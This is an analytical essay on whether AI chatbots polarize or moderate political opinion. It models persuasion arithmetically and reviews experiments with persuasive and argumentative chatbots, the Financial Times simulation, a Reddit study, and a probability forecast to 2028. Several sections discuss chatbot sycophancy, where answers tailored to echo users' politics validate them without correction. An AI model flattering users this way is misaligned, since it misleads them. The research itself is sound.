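A slanted AI can still narrow the gap between the parties. An AI at 90 pulls both parties to the left but brings them 8 points closer, because Republicans start further from 90. With the 28% discount that DiGiuseppe and Robison found after their heavy warning, the gap still narrows, but by less. Republicans would have to discount an AI at 90 by more than two-thirds before the gap grew.

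In the earlier tax example, a 60% discount was enough to widen the gap, but that example assumed the Democrat would move 8 points toward an answer she already mostly believed. In this model, people who largely agree with the AI barely move. The evidence leans toward the model. In Hackenburg's *Levers* study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further than average, although Aldahoul's party result pointed the other way.

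Separate chatbots are a bigger threat than distrust. If each party has its own AI and gives it full weight, the result is:

new gap = 40 + 0.2 × (distance between the AIs − 40)

The gap between the parties grows only if the AIs they use are further apart than the parties are. If the parties are at 30 and 70, chatbots at 40 and 60 would bring them closer, even if nobody used the other side's. If some people used a shared AI at 50 and the rest used partisan ones at 20 and 80, the gap would widen only if more than two-thirds of each party chose the partisan version.

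An accurate AI answer can divide the parties on a factual question when they start out equally wrong. Suppose both put a true claim at 40 and the AI puts it at 90. Democrats move 10 points and Republicans, who discount the answer by 28%, move 7.2, which opens a gap of 2.8 points. If both kept having such conversations and forgot nothing, the gap would reach about 6.6 points after the fifth and then shrink as the Republicans caught up. Had the Republicans started more than about 19 points behind, the first conversation would have narrowed the gap, despite the discount. Distrust is therefore most likely to create new factual divisions on topics that haven't yet become partisan.

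The 20% is roughly the effect of a chatbot told to persuade. It would move a person at 30 by 14 points toward a chatbot arguing for 100, close to the 15.2 points that opponents moved in the *Levers* study. Aldahoul's participants barely moved when the chatbot behaved naturally, so the right figure for a short, ordinary chat may be near zero. The model also omits everything people hear between conversations.

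### The Financial Times simulation

The most widely discussed evidence that chatbots moderate opinion is John Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He reported that every major chatbot he tested drew people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. He also reported that this held after he accounted for sycophancy and for which party's supporters use which chatbot.

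Language models, not people, played the users in these conversations. Burn-Murdoch started with tens of thousands of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). According to James Rosen-Birch's critical article for UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch then gave some of the simulated users opinions from the survey and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He calculated a user's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

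That is the same arithmetic as the model above. It moves every user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot, so anyone more extreme than the chatbot must end up less extreme. The simulation can't show how far people move, or whether they move at all. Rosen-Birch points out that the persuasion study Burn-Murdoch cited for his weights tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and did not find a universal 20% shift.

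The simulation gives useful evidence about the chatbots' political positions. If Burn-Murdoch's description is right, hardliners in both parties get answers more moderate than their own views, even when the chatbot knows their politics. Rosen-Birch objects that the column ignores sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch says he accounted for it. A fairer objection is that simulated users may not push back as persistently as angry real ones. This matters because Bisbee's scripted users got far more agreement by arguing.

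A centre-left GPT and a centre-right Grok correspond to the chatbots at 40 and 60 in the model. If users sorted themselves between the two, this would reduce the benefit of a shared source without polarizing anyone.

### Chatbots told to aim for the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials that measured real people's opinions. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For one group, Walter instructed the model to persuade people toward 4 (keep support at its current level) and gave it fact-checked arguments for each side. With the other group, it discussed the war without trying to change anyone's mind.

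The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and did not change in the comparison group. In the simple model, this corresponds to participants moving 15% of the way toward an AI in the middle. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 4% to 30%. Liberals and conservatives were about equally persuadable, and an effect was still detectable a month later, when 70% of participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey.

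Most participants did not change their answer. People who talked with the persuasive chatbot trusted it less and enjoyed the conversation less than the comparison group did, but they reported learning more. They also said they understood their opponents better. Their feelings toward those opponents and their belief that opponents shared their moral values hardly changed.

Walter instructed the comparison chatbot to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their opinions. If that kept some of them from moving toward the middle on their own, the persuasive chatbot's advantage over no conversation would be smaller than 15%. The comparison group is also a short test of a sycophantic chatbot, and six minutes of validation did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives.

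The second trial, in August 2025, was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Roughly 280 people talked with the AI, a similar number talked with a human who could earn $1 for moving them toward the middle, and a similar number read the arguments as plain text. Opinions moved toward the middle in all three groups, though the shift was not significant among those who talked with a human. The three groups did not differ significantly.

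This trial had no untreated group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so regression to the mean could explain part of the movement. The AI conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human conversations, but additional arguments from the AI were associated with less movement. Participants in every group gave 20 to 25 cents when they could share $1 with someone who disagreed with them.

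The wider problem with both trials is that Walter told the chatbot to moderate people's views. The trials show that a chatbot can do this, though a page of text did it equally well. People who ask ChatGPT about Ukraine in everyday use haven't chosen a depolarization programme, so the results may not apply to them. The middle of a scale also isn't necessarily the right answer. Here it meant keeping aid at its current level, which was the policy at the time.

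### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) used chatbots built on GPT-4o-mini that argued against whatever the person believed, rather than for a middle position. In early 2025, 1,035 Americans in two experiments rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Most then discussed the issue on which they held the most extreme view. One chatbot was blunt, while another hedged, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. A comparison group talked about firefighters.

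Both styles reduced extremity by a little under 0.3 standard deviations compared with the firefighter chat. By a rough conversion, that is about 0.3 points on a scale where 5 is the most extreme and participants started near 4.1, or roughly 8%. People with a low opinion of AI moved about as much as everyone else, which fits the earlier finding that general attitudes to machines matter less than suspicion of a particular machine.

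The firefighter group was essential because choosing each person's most extreme answer can also cause regression to the mean. By the same rough conversion, people who talked only about firefighters moved 0.3 or 0.4 points toward the middle without hearing any political arguments. Walter's immigration trial could not have detected such a shift.

The chatbot's style made a large difference to how people felt about their opponents. People who talked with the chatbot that listened felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them than people who chatted about firefighters, by 0.23 standard deviations, and warmer than people who talked with the blunt chatbot, by 0.55. The blunt chatbot therefore left people colder toward their opponents than the firefighter chat did, even though it made their opinions more moderate. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately after the conversation, so it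 is unknown how long either effect lasts.

A third design had participants do the arguing. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, mostly with a chatbot that took the other side. The researchers expected a heated debate to entrench people who defended their own opinion, but found no sign of this. Those people moved toward the other side, and their feelings toward their opponents improved more than those of people who argued against their own view. In Little and Nunnari's earlier experiment, having to argue a side distorted how people took in facts. Zhu's participants could have resisted in the same way, but on average their views still shifted toward the other side.

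The chatbot itself did not consistently help, however. Zhu and colleagues also had 58 people write an essay alone, and when they pooled both kinds of task, the AI conversations improved feelings no more than the essays did. With so few essay writers, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Beyond argumentation* reports a related approach from Stanford, in which the AI used Socratic questioning to get people to spell out supporting arguments. People with extreme positions moderated them, gave more to the other party's causes and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest on abortion and among people who had been unsure of their views, seldom met the other side, or followed political leaders closely. Walter found no comparable change in behaviour.

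### Reddit after ChatGPT

People also read political posts that others wrote with a chatbot. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that members of Congress use. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

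In Wang and colleagues' analysis, liberal-leaning commenters became more liberal by 0.003, about 0.15% of the scale, and conservative-leaning commenters became more conservative by about the same amount. They describe this shift as enough to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which can only be true if most comments score very close to zero. Hostility fell in the same period.

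The polarization result may not survive a look at where it comes from. Wang and colleagues' own estimates imply these averages, measured against autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative language:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
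| After ChatGPT's release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group moved much when ChatGPT arrived. They had drifted toward each other a year earlier, and the researchers treat the lack of a second drift as an effect of ChatGPT. The first drift looks like regression to the mean, because the researchers classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the start of December 2021, a span that includes the period in the table's first row. That would also explain why the estimated effect is about four times as large among people who seldom posted, since it is hard to judge someone's politics from a few comments.

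The fall in hostility doesn't have this problem, because nobody sorted posters by how hostile they were. But hostility fell more among frequent posters than among occasional ones, and the study's measures suggest that the occasional posters were the ones using ChatGPT. So something else may have calmed the forum after the November midterm elections.

Forum comments that a detection program classed as AI-written tended to lean the same way as the post they answered, whatever their author's usual politics, while human replies did so much less. This pattern is consistent with sycophancy, though the detector makes mistakes and the data cover only ChatGPT's first three months. Wang and colleagues, too, studied language rather than belief.

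### The case for each side

The argument that chatbots moderate political views starts by comparing them with social media. Dan Williams, a writer who calls chatbots a "technocratising force", argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models move it back, according to Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason, which is that AI companies build their models mainly for businesses, whose lawyers and bankers need accurate answers, whereas social media feeds reward whatever holds attention. If a Republican asks ChatGPT about tax revenue instead of scrolling through angry posts, even an answer he discounts could leave him closer to the evidence than the posts would.

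This argument depends on chatbots taking time away from feeds, which none of the experiments tested. People in both parties mostly use the same few products, which supports the argument, as do the experiments in which people argued with an AI and moved toward its position.

The case for polarization is that these experiments made the AI disagree with users, which it often doesn't do by default. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a study in which conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make people doubt their beliefs, even though participants said they wanted more challenge. Memory, longer conversations and custom instructions all give a chatbot more to adapt to. A user who hears his own opinions back every day, better written and with sources, may become harder for anything else to persuade, and no experiment has lasted long enough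 to rule that out.

In the simple model, though, a chatbot has to adapt its answers a great deal before it widens the gap between partisans. In Timoneda's test, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion were 36 points apart on a 100-point scale, which would still draw together a strong conservative and a strong liberal who started 80 points apart. If the conservative switched to Grok and it took a position, the answers would be about 83 points apart and the gap would barely change. The greater danger of agreeable chatbots is probably that they fail to moderate anyone's views, rather than that they polarize people.

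### A forecast

Suppose that by the end of 2028 researchers run a large trial comparing US partisans who use ordinary chatbots for political questions over several months with people who don't. The table gives rough probabilities for the gap in policy opinions. These are judgements based on the evidence above, not outputs of the model.

| Conditions in 2028 | Chance of these conditions | Gap narrows | No detectable change | Gap widens |
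|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties use the same chatbots, and discounts stay below half | 70% | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Both use the same chatbots, but one party discounts them by more than half | 20% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Most political chats are with AIs further apart than the parties | 10% | 5% | 35% | 60% |

Weighting the conditions by how likely they are gives about a 30% chance that the gap narrows, 55% that it doesn't detectably change and 15% that it widens. No detectable change is most likely because unprompted chatbots have so far barely moved opinions in short conversations.

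Factual beliefs should respond more. If the parties already disagree about a checkable fact and use the same chatbots, the gap between them has perhaps a 50% chance of narrowing and a 10% chance of widening. If both start equally uninformed and one distrusts the chatbot, there is about a 50% chance that a new gap of a few points will open. Partisans' feelings about each other have around a 15% chance of becoming lastingly warmer and a 10% chance of becoming lastingly colder, since the effects that Kim and colleagues found faded within weeks and Walter found hardly any.

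Several measurements would justify changing these numbers:

| What to watch | Latest evidence | What would raise the odds of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the answers each party gets from one chatbot | About 3% of the scale from ChatGPT's memory, in the Princeton audit | A difference approaching that between the parties' own opinions |
| Use of chatbots with a party reputation | Grok users are at most about 18% of Republicans and leaners | Most partisans asking their political questions there |
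| Discount on a named chatbot, without a warning from researchers | Not yet measured for ChatGPT | More than two-thirds in one party |
| Movement after ordinary conversations | Near zero after three minutes | Lasting movement toward each user's own starting side |

The last row deserves the most attention. Even a small effect from ordinary use would matter more than the large effects from chatbots instructed to persuade, because it would apply to millions of conversations that no campaign or researcher had arranged. Long trials could also show whether people who talk to chatbots spend less time on partisan feeds, as Kotran's argument requires.
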